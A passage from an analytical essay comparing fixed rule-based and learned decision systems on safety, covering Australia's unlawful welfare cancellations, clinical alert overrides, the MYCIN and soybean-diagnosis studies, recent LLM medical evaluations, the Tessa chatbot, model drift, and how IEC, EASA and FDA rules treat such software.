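The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and reversed about 93 per cent. Almost any test would have revealed an error rate that high. If the agency had properly investigated ten findings picked at random, the chance of all ten proving correct would have been about one in 350 billion.

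Fixed rules produced both MiDAS's automatic findings and Robodebt's debts. Officials could have written both procedures on one page and understood every line. Readable rules help only if someone with the authority to stop the system reads them and knows the people they will affect.

### "Must" becomes "may"

The rule at the centre of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework was lawful when the government introduced it in 2018. Under the framework, people who receive income support have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Repeated failures bring them into a "Penalty Zone". A third failure there could lead to cancellation, which means at least four weeks without payment and a new application. The law required this result, and the software matched it:

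persistent failure ∧ no reasonable excuse → cancel

In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the provision for reducing or cancelling the payment, so the decision-maker now had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. One official example was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. A rule with a fixed conclusion cannot represent "may", because the law leaves the conclusion open.

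Nobody changed the software. Officials still decided whether a person had a reasonable excuse, but the system cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded that there was none. It made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the government paused cancellations in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46 per cent of those people were First Nations Australians, who made up about 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

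The responsible department, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), had drafted the amendment. Its policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". At a meeting four days later, DEWR said it intended no change to existing processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia raised the matter again.

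Quality checks also missed the fault. DEWR's tests confirmed that the software followed its business rules, but those rules were outdated. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not be assured that the tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia had a process for finding decisions that legislation didn't support, but its staff believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so these decisions didn't stand out to them.

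The fault lasted 17 months before outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023, while advising on something else. DEWR then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, although it had draft legal advice by March 2024. The pause didn't cover a separate provision, under which another 45 people automatically lost their payments. The department didn't pause that provision until September 2024. To stop a harmful action, an operator has to find every rule that can cause it.

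### The framework's return

Later reviews found wider problems. InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe* reports that DEWR had corrected three programming errors and repaid more than $1.2 million to people whose payments it had wrongly reduced. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system between December 2024 and June 2025, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) presents the final version of that review. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. It found that the system had become increasingly unstable and that repeated changes had caused unexpected consequences.

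The government is now restarting the framework in stages. In August 2026, Duggan, who heads DEWR as its Secretary, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused powers would resume only when he was satisfied that the decision processes and software followed the law. According to DEWR, two powers resumed on 26 October 2026: cancelling the payments of people who don't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and suspending payments to people who refuse work. The power behind the 985 unlawful decisions remains paused, and DEWR expects to restore it in early 2027 with more human involvement.

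In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre and four other groups object that the department hasn't shown how its processes will prevent further unlawful decisions. They say officials cancelled payments more than 80,000 times in a single year under the reconnection power that has just returned. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. This estimate is unofficial and is more than 300 times the number the Ombudsman examined.

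In 2022, Parliament had also required safeguards for digital decisions, covering matters such as human rights, privacy and freedom from bias. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, but it resumed using the two powers before the safeguards were in force.

### Do appeals and human review work?

Human review catches some errors. Before imposing a penalty, Services Australia talks to the person about the alleged failure, which a private employment service has usually reported. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it rejected about 4,900 of 18,170 alleged failures (27 per cent). Common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about what the person had to do.

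An earlier stage of review had an even larger effect. In three months of 2024, Services Australia assessed whether 3,820 people could meet the requirements that an employment service had set them, and decided that 51 per cent could not. In most of those cases the person had disclosed something new, such as a problem the employment service hadn't recorded. A conversation helps because people can mention facts that the rules don't cover.

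The same reviewers nevertheless let through the 985 unlawful cancellations. They looked for a reasonable excuse because the process required it, but neither the software nor their guidance included a step for deciding whether cancellation was appropriate. Human review protects people only if the reviewer has the time, information and power to reach a different result.

Appeals depend on the affected person knowing that something is wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that penalty letters gave too little explanation and didn't make clear that people could take their case to a tribunal. In one of four recorded calls that investigators examined, the official didn't mention the right to a review. Almost a quarter of the people whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading. A low number of appeals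 from such a group is poor evidence that the decisions are right.

Compensation was slow too. By December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received about $873,000 in total, an average of about $1,445 each. The department had decided most claims from its own records, and people who wanted more had to find old evidence of their losses. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this unfair because the government had made the error.

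### Warnings that doctors dismiss

A correct alert can also fail because the doctor dismisses it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. One reason is alert fatigue, which *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* describes as the result of alerts taking up too much time and mental energy. Clinicians then begin to dismiss relevant warnings along with irrelevant ones.

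Doctors are often right to override alerts, so a high override rate isn't always a sign of danger. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that doctors overrode about 53 per cent of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged 53 per cent of a sample of these overrides appropriate. This means that out of every 100 alerts, doctors accepted about 47, rightly dismissed 28 and wrongly dismissed 25.

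As a group, the doctors neither followed the decision aid completely nor ignored it, which doesn't fit the folklore Rushby repeated that users do one or the other. The average could still include some doctors who accept everything and others who dismiss every alert unread.

Other research confirms that people can follow advice too readily. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined several studies and found that wrong advice from a computer made a wrong decision about 26 per cent more likely than no advice at all. If unaided doctors made the wrong decision in 20 out of 100 difficult cases, wrong advice would raise this to about 25. Most of the doctors who were right on their own would still reject the wrong advice, so human judgement provides some protection. This protection is weakest when the advice looks plausible and the doctor is unsure.

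### Fewer alerts, or stronger ones

Removing the alerts that doctors nearly always dismiss for good reasons can reduce alert fatigue. But an alert that is irrelevant 99 times in 100 may prevent a death the other time, so reviewers have to examine why doctors dismissed it as well as how often.

Designers can also make the most serious warnings harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomised trial with almost 2,000 clinicians. Some received an alert that nearly prevented them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients taking warfarin. Clinicians who received the alert followed the advice about 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent in the control group.

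The alert succeeded by the usual measure, but the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. The rule was medically sound in general, but these patients were exceptions. Their doctors could have overridden an ordinary alert at once.

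## What do comparisons on the same task show?

The failures in the previous section don't show whether a learned system would have done better, because nobody ran one on the same patients or welfare claims. In a fair comparison, both systems get the same cases, and the judges don't know which system gave which answer. Few studies meet this standard, and several famous studies compare a program with people instead of with another program.

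### MYCIN against physicians

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from hospital records, looking for difficult ones of several kinds. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summary. The treatment given by the patient's own doctors was the tenth prescription for each case.

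Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They could call a prescription equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The researchers also counted the cases in which a prescription failed to treat a treatable microbe. The table counts the first two ratings together as acceptable and leaves out some of the prescribers:

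| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most raters approved (of 10) | Cases with a treatable microbe left untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

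MYCIN led the best human by two ratings out of 80. The differences among all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but that comparison includes the student's low scores, so it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist.

The last column matters most for safety, and it doesn't follow the ratings. The highest-rated specialist left one treatable infection untreated, while the lowest-rated one left none. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half the raters wanted two drugs. The patients' own doctors also treated every treatable microbe, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases. In six of those, one drug or none would have been enough, so the extra drugs added a needless risk of side effects.

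Ten cases are too few to show that serious failures are rare. Even if they had been a random sample, ten cases without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

Testing a system on typical cases instead of difficult ones can make it look more reliable than it is. Rushby reports that R1's testers took the ten most recent orders each time, and many of these were trivial. A year after R1 passed, a human expert was still changing 40 to 50 per cent of its configurations.

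### Simple formulas against human judges

Expert systems copy the reasoning of experts, but psychologists had already found that simple formulas often predict better than people. One such formula, a linear model, multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brings together several comparisons that Dawes had analysed with Bernard Corrigan. In one of them, 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon predicted the grades of 90 psychology students in Illinois from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by classmates.

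The results are correlations between predicted and actual grades, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.37 |
| Linear model that imitates a judge | 0.43 |
| Linear model with random weights | 0.51 |
| Fitted linear model, tested on students not used to fit it | 0.57 |
| Linear model with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Fitted linear model, tested on the students used to fit it | 0.69 |

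Rushby compares the judges' 0.37 with the fitted model's 0.69 and calls the judges experts, but they were students. The 0.69 also overstates the fitted model's performance, because it was measured on the students whose grades were used to set the model's weights. On other students the model scored 0.57, slightly less than the equal-weights model.

To use equal weights, a person chooses the measures, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. The result is close to a fixed rule that a person wrote. The study therefore shows that adding up the evidence consistently works better than unaided judgement, but not that learned weights are better than written ones. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per measure before they do better than equal ones, and this study had nine per measure.

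The experts' knowledge still matters, because somebody has to decide what to measure. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded specific features and then rated overall severity. A formula based on those features predicted how long patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings didn't.

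Statistical formulas often do better than people, but many studies find no such advantage. *Statistical Prediction Rules Out-Perform Expert Human Judgments*, a forum article, cites Grove and Meehl's 1996 review of 136 studies. Formulas did better in 64 studies, people did better in eight, and the other 64 found little difference.

Correlation is also a weak measure of safety. Remus and Jenicke objected that it ignores how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that a university choosing students needs only a good ranking of applicants, and that Remus and Jenicke hadn't specified any weighting of mistakes that would change the result. His reply is reasonable for admissions but less convincing for medicine, where missing a fatal infection is much worse than treating a mild one unnecessarily.

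### An expert system against a formula

Rushby knew of only one study that compared linear models directly with an expert system. The task was to predict the severity of hailstorms from radar images. Researchers built a linear model of each of seven human forecasters from their judgements of 75 cases. On those 75 cases, six of the seven models predicted better than the expert system.

On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system did better than all seven, scoring 0.38 against their 0.32 to 0.34. A linear model fitted to the real outcomes of the first 75 cases scored 0.36. The order may have reversed because the researchers ran the first test on the cases they had used to build the models.

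Rushby concludes that a linear model might compete with an expert system on some tasks at a tiny fraction of the cost, but that it can't explain its results or detect exceptional cases. If a formula for choosing antibiotics only subtracted points for an allergy, a drug with enough points in its favour could still be chosen for a patient who is allergic to it.

### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

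Most comparisons change several things at once, such as who wrote the knowledge and whether people can read it. A University of Illinois project came closer to changing only one. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes PLANT/ds, a program with two sets of readable rules for the same 17 diseases. Both sets used facts a grower could observe without a microscope, such as the season, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

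The researchers wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' explanations of how they made each diagnosis. A learning program worked out the other set from a few hundred plants that pathologists had diagnosed.

Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in a reprint of work from 1980, report that the learned rules put the correct disease first in about 98 per cent of 340 test cases, compared with about 72 per cent for the experts' rules. One likely reason is that pathologists can diagnose a plant more easily than they can explain how they do it. R1's developers had the same trouble when they asked experts to list exceptions.

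The learned rules were readable, but they didn't always reflect what a disease is. Purple seed stain discolours the seeds. The learned rule for it had two alternative sets of conditions, and the second was:

leaves normal ∧ seeds abnormal ∧ seed size normal → purple seed stain

This alternative does not refer to seed colour. Its three conditions may have been enough to separate purple seed stain from the other diseases in the examples. But if a new disease damaged the seeds without changing their size or affecting the leaves, the rule would classify it as purple seed stain. A pathologist could notice this by reading the rule, but not from the test scores.

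PLANT/ds also scored how well each rule matched a plant, from 0 to 1, and gave no diagnosis if the best score was too low. The researchers set the minimum by experiment, at 0.65 for the experts' rules and 0.8 for the learned ones. The minimum wouldn't prevent the error with the new disease, because all three conditions would hold and the rule would match perfectly.

Later work raised doubts about the data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports an analysis by Marion Edwards, who could not reproduce the published results with a public version of the data. Edwards got a second version from Michalski's group and found that the two disagreed. For the disease phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data fitted the learned rule and the second version fitted the experts' rule, so Edwards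 couldn't tell which was right.

The public data also described 144 plants as having normal stems that had fallen over, which is a contradiction. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". When Edwards corrected this and other contradictions, the average rate of correct identification barely changed, from 82.9 to 83.0 per cent, but the number of plants that his rules wrongly identified as having brown stem rot fell by 73. The average rate did not show this improvement, which matters because such errors could lead a farmer to treat a field for the wrong disease.

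### Satellite faults

The soybean program learned from experts' diagnoses, so it could also learn their mistakes. Pearce (1988), in *The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models*, generated examples without asking experts to diagnose anything. He wanted rules for finding faults in a satellite's electrical power system, and produced them in three steps:

1. He built a qualitative model of the power system, which describes how the parts affect each other without needing exact numbers.
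2. A program simulated the failure of every component in the model and recorded the results.
3. A learning algorithm turned these examples into diagnostic rules.

Pearce compared the learned rules with an existing expert system on a separate satellite simulator. According to Rushby, the existing system had 110 hand-written rules and correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The learned system had 75 rules, diagnosed all 14 and took half as long to develop. A checking program found seven problems in the hand-written rules and none in the learned ones.

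Both systems used fixed rules, so the learned rules' better results can't be explained by an ability to change in use. But four extra failures are weak evidence. If the two systems were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, the one with learned rules would still have a 1 in 16 chance of being right all four times. Pearce was also testing his own method, and one badly written expert system doesn't show what a well-written one could do.

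The learned rules correctly diagnosed every component failure in the qualitative model. This guarantee depends on how well the model matches the real satellite. If two wires in the satellite can touch and the model omits that fault, the learning algorithm gets no example of it. Pearce therefore says that validation becomes a matter of checking that the model behaves like the real device. Rushby considers this an improvement, because engineers can examine a description of the power system more easily than a list of rules derived from it.

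The early learning algorithms also couldn't handle faults whose diagnosis requires reasoning about the order of events. *Inducing Temporal Fault Diagnostic Rules from a Qualitative Model* describes how a later learning program, Golem, produced rules for such faults, again using examples from a simulated satellite power supply.

### Recent comparisons in medicine

Medical researchers now compare hand-built systems with large language models. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model for Clinical Diagnoses*, tested DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. People wrote its knowledge base, which links diseases to symptoms and test results. The researchers gave DXplain, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini the same 36 unpublished cases and checked whether each system's list of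 possible diagnoses included the right one:

| System | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini | 58% | 39% |

DXplain did best in both conditions, but the differences were small given how few cases were tested. With laboratory results, it found three more diagnoses than ChatGPT and five more than Gemini. The researchers worked at the hospital that makes DXplain. The study shows that an old hand-built system could match general-purpose models that had no special medical design, but OpenAI and Google have since replaced the tested versions with stronger ones, so the result may not apply to today's models.

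Triage advice tells people how urgently they need care, and its accuracy can vary widely between systems of the same kind. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople for self-triage decisions*. The accuracy of symptom-checking apps ranged from 11.5 to 90 per cent. Language models scored between 57.8 and 76 per cent, and people without medical training between 47.3 and 62.4 per cent. The apps use various methods, and the studies used different cases, so these ranges can't show which method is best. But a patient who picked an app only because it wasn't a language model could get much better or much worse advice.

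These percentages count all wrong answers equally. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful errors by testing 31 language models on 100 real requests from primary-care doctors for specialist advice. Specialists judged how much harm each possible action could do. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to about 22 per cent of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. The best models were safer than the generalist physicians in the study. Models' scores on standard tests of medical knowledge only moderately predicted their safety.

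That study did not compare the models with a rule-based system. Its method would work well for testing one, because a rule base with missing rules also causes harm by omission.

### Tessa, a scripted chatbot that began to improvise

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders that led users through a fixed programme about body image, using replies researchers had written in advance. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women at high risk. Women who used Tessa became somewhat less concerned about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list, and the difference remained after six months.

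The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. In spring 2023 the charity announced that it was closing its telephone helpline, which drew attention to Tessa. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, published the advice Tessa had given her, which included losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This is ordinary dieting advice but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline the next day.

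The researchers hadn't written that advice. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added a feature that generated answers to users' questions. The charity said it hadn't known about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it. The randomised trial had tested only the scripted version, so it gave no evidence about the generated answers.

Tessa is one of the clearest cases where a ban on changing the program would have prevented a particular harm. The scripted version could send only replies that somebody had written, so a reviewer could have read them all and confirmed that none recommended a diet. A language model with frozen parameters wouldn't have offered the same protection, because it can still produce new sentences.

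But the case doesn't show that the script was safe in every conversation. A fixed reply can be harmless by itself but wrong as an answer to a particular message. Transcripts of the earlier version showed that it sometimes misunderstood distressed users and replied with cheerful encouragement. Nobody knows how often either version did harm, so their rates of harm can't be compared.

### Why the more accurate system can be less safe

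Suppose a clinic tests two triage programs on the same 1,000 patients. Each program sends patients either to the emergency department or home:

| | Rule base | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 960 |
| Unnecessary emergency visits | 98 | 30 |
| Emergencies sent home | 2 | 10 |

The learned system is more accurate, at 96 per cent against 90, but it sends five times as many emergencies home. To compare the harm, the clinic has to decide how many unnecessary visits, c, are as bad as one missed emergency. The rule base then does 98 + 2c units of harm and the learned system does 30 + 10c. These are equal when c is 8.5, so the rule base is safer if a missed emergency is more than 8.5 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

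These numbers are invented, and different ones could just as easily favour the learned system. Developers can also change the balance between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits by adjusting the level of risk at which a program sends someone to hospital. A fair comparison should therefore set both systems to miss the same number of emergencies and then count the unnecessary visits.

The consequences of errors also depend on whether people can predict them. A wrong rule can harm many people, as Robodebt's did, but once someone finds the error, a programmer can correct the rule and identify everyone who met its conditions. A language model's errors may depend on small differences in wording, so finding one error may be little help in predicting the next.

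Plausible errors are more dangerous than obvious ones because users are less likely to catch them. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who could do better overall. If staff always noticed and corrected the obvious errors, those errors did little harm, and the formula could still have helped with less obvious cases.

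A system that can decline to answer needs a different kind of comparison. Suppose one program answers 60 of 100 cases and gets 57 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 90 right. The first is right in 95 per cent of the cases it answers, compared with 90 per cent for the second. But the second might also get 57 of the same 60 cases right, which would make it equally accurate on those. It would then give 33 right answers and seven wrong ones in the 40 cases the first program declines. Whether those seven errors make it less safe depends on how soon a specialist sees those 40 patients when the first program is used.

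Learned systems can also decline to answer, for example when their estimated confidence is low. If a researcher lets the rule-based system refuse difficult cases but makes the learned system answer them, the results will reflect that difference in policy as well as any difference between the two kinds of program.

The range of tasks can also make a comparison misleading. A test with only meningitis cases doesn't measure whether a language model knows that a cholera patient needs fluids, or how much harm it might do by answering questions that MYCIN couldn't accept. The MYCIN study measured how well the programs and people chose drugs once they had a written summary, but a general chatbot may first have to work out from a vague message that the patient has an infection.

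### Frozen models after the test

The results of a comparison can also go out of date, because a frozen model stays the same while patients, treatments and records change. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*. They built seven models to predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals and tested them on nine later years of admissions. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk.

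A model can become poorly calibrated and still rank patients correctly. For example, a model might assign a 30 per cent risk to each of 100 patients and a 10 per cent risk to each of another 100. At first, 30 patients in the higher group and 10 in the lower group develop the condition. Better care later halves these numbers to 15 and 5. The model still ranks the groups correctly, but its risk estimates are now twice as high as they should be. If doctors give a treatment with serious side effects to everyone whose predicted risk is above 20 per cent, they will treat 100 patients whose real risk is only 15 per cent.

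A change in record-keeping can harm a model's predictions more than a gradual change in patients. Nestor and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on older hospital records and tested them on newer ones. In 2008 the hospital switched record systems, which changed how it stored many measurements. One model's score for predicting deaths fell by 0.29 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

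The researchers then used experts' definitions to group different codes for the same clinical measurement, and trained the model on these groups, which reduced the fall to 0.06. In this case, human-written knowledge made a learned system more stable. Fixed rules also need protection from code changes, since the amiodarone alert failed when another system changed a drug's code.

Rules can become outdated even when the codes stay the same. Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to frequent updates, including dosage advice that was more recent than any textbook. If its developers had stopped updating it after the study, its medical knowledge would have fallen further behind each year, and the 65 per cent result might no longer have reflected its performance. A hospital that relies on a comparison therefore has to repeat it on recent patients, with the versions of both systems that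 it uses.

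## How do standards and laws treat fixed and learning systems?

Regulators could separate lower-risk from higher-risk software by whether it follows written rules, learns from data, or changes after release. The main standards and laws use different criteria, and some depend mostly on what the software does and who uses it.

### Industrial safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It ranks these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that act only on demand, SIL 1 allows dangerous failures in fewer than one in 10 demands, and SIL 4 in fewer than one in 10,000.

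Part 3 of the standard lists software techniques and grades each one for each level. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog post from a chip maker, says the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry in the 2010 edition is narrower than this summary. It reads "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and concerns AI that helps a running system to predict or correct faults. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to justify it and get the safety assessor's agreement.

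This entry doesn't favour written rules over learning. Part 7, which describes the techniques, suggests that developers might derive the AI's rules directly from the specification and check them against it, so a hand-written rule base that corrected faults would get the same grade as a neural network. "Dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system moves its functions to other hardware after a failure, also gets that grade, whether or not it uses AI. The standard does recommend decision tables for specifying software, and ONCOCIN's dosing rules would fit in one. Engineers could therefore get a favourable grade or a warning for much the same knowledge, depending on what they call it and what it does while the system runs.

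Newer documents deal with AI more fully. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

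A small rule base with meaningful terms would probably belong in Class I, but one with thousands of interacting rules might not. A very small neural network might earn a better class than the label "neural network" suggests. The classes depend on the evidence engineers can produce, which is more relevant to safety than whether people wrote the knowledge or the system learned it.

A technical report only gives information, so the same committee is preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI except where noted, with particular detail on machine learning. It also covers the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

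### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is starting its AI rules with machine learning. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its plan for the new rules, builds on its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. That guidance covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. It offers no route to approval for a system that keeps learning in flight.

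EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers machine learning from labelled and unlabelled examples, and that EASA will later extend the framework to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, list logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the technologies that need guidance, so the later date for knowledge-based systems isn't an exemption. Until that guidance exists, a fixed rule base on an aircraft would presumably go through the ordinary process for airborne software, which requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. If a wrong rule could cause a crash, its developers would have to meet the strictest level, even though people wrote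 the rule and can read it.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguished algorithms by whether they change after release. It defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input and "does not change with use". Its examples were look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers, so the category included both fixed rules and frozen models. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked.

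The maker of a locked device generally has to apply to FDA again if changing either a rule or a parameter could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

In December 2022 Congress created another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying each time. FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, first issued in final form in December 2024, recommends three parts:

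- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the criteria that each must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose the hospital program from the first section were a regulated device. Its maker could plan to add new patient records every three months and release each update only if it passed a test on a fixed set of patients, referring at least 60 per cent of those with the disease and no more than 5 per cent of the others. The new clinic's records pushed the risk estimate below the threshold for referral, so the updated program would refer nobody and fail the test, and the old version would stay in use.

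The test would stop this update even if nobody knew the clinic had entered its diagnoses wrongly. But if the records reflected a real change in the patients, it would block an improvement until the maker had collected new test cases and, if necessary, returned to the FDA.

A plan can cover automatic updates as well as manual ones, so US law doesn't rule out learning in use. Plans also aren't limited to AI, so the maker of a rule-based device could use one for regular edits, such as changing dose limits to match a new edition of a guideline.

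### When medical advice counts as a device

Much medical software never faces these requirements, because US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
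2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

None of these criteria mentions rules or learning, but the fourth is easier to meet with readable rules. In one FDA example, a program follows practice guidelines to list treatments for kidney failure. It isn't a device if, among other things, it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria and points out missing data. In another, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor can't tell which facts the algorithm considered, whether its development and validation data were properly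 independent, or which variables most influenced the result.

The maker of the mammogram program could fix these failures by disclosing more. FDA accepts machine learning as one of the methods that a product's labelling may describe. But even without machine learning, a program that ranks depression treatments by searching published studies is a device if it doesn't show doctors the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

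FDA does not consider the fourth criterion met for critical, time-sensitive decisions, even when the software's rules are readable, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, so MYCIN's advice on a slow infection might have received similar treatment. But MYCIN's advice on meningitis, which can kill within a day, would probably make the program a device.

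FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version, which critics thought imposed conditions with little basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current version still excludes many programs that can do serious harm when they fail. Its examples of software that need not be a device include alerts about drug allergies and drug interactions. A changed drug code could therefore disable a hospital alert that FDA never supervised.

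### Woebot and the cost of approval

Woebot, a chatbot that operated in more than 120 countries, should have benefited if regulators treated scripted systems more leniently. It guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes it as using language processing to interpret messages and a simple rule-based system to deliver the therapy. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that the commercial version appears to have kept relying on scripted logic.

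Woebot was under FDA's authority even though it followed a script. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients, rather than professionals, meets the definition of a device whatever method it uses, although FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk products. In 2021 FDA gave the company's treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation gives a company more contact with FDA and faster review, but the company must still show that its product is safe and effective.

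Woebot Health retired the app on 30 June 2025. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements. Both were already problems before the company tried to add generative AI. FDA had no guidance at the time on how to test products based on large language models, which made the way forward less certain. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* also cites competition from language-model tools whose makers did not seek approval.

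One founder's account is some evidence against the idea that a script makes approval easy, though it can't establish how FDA treats scripted products in general. Reviewers can read a whole script, as they could have read Tessa's, but they also need evidence that the therapy works. A trial with hundreds of patients costs about the same whether a person or a model wrote the replies. Woebot's competitors gained their advantage by staying out of the approval process, so they don't show that learned systems pass more easily. Woebot Health also kept nine people working on a new product that would avoid FDA.

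### The European definition of AI

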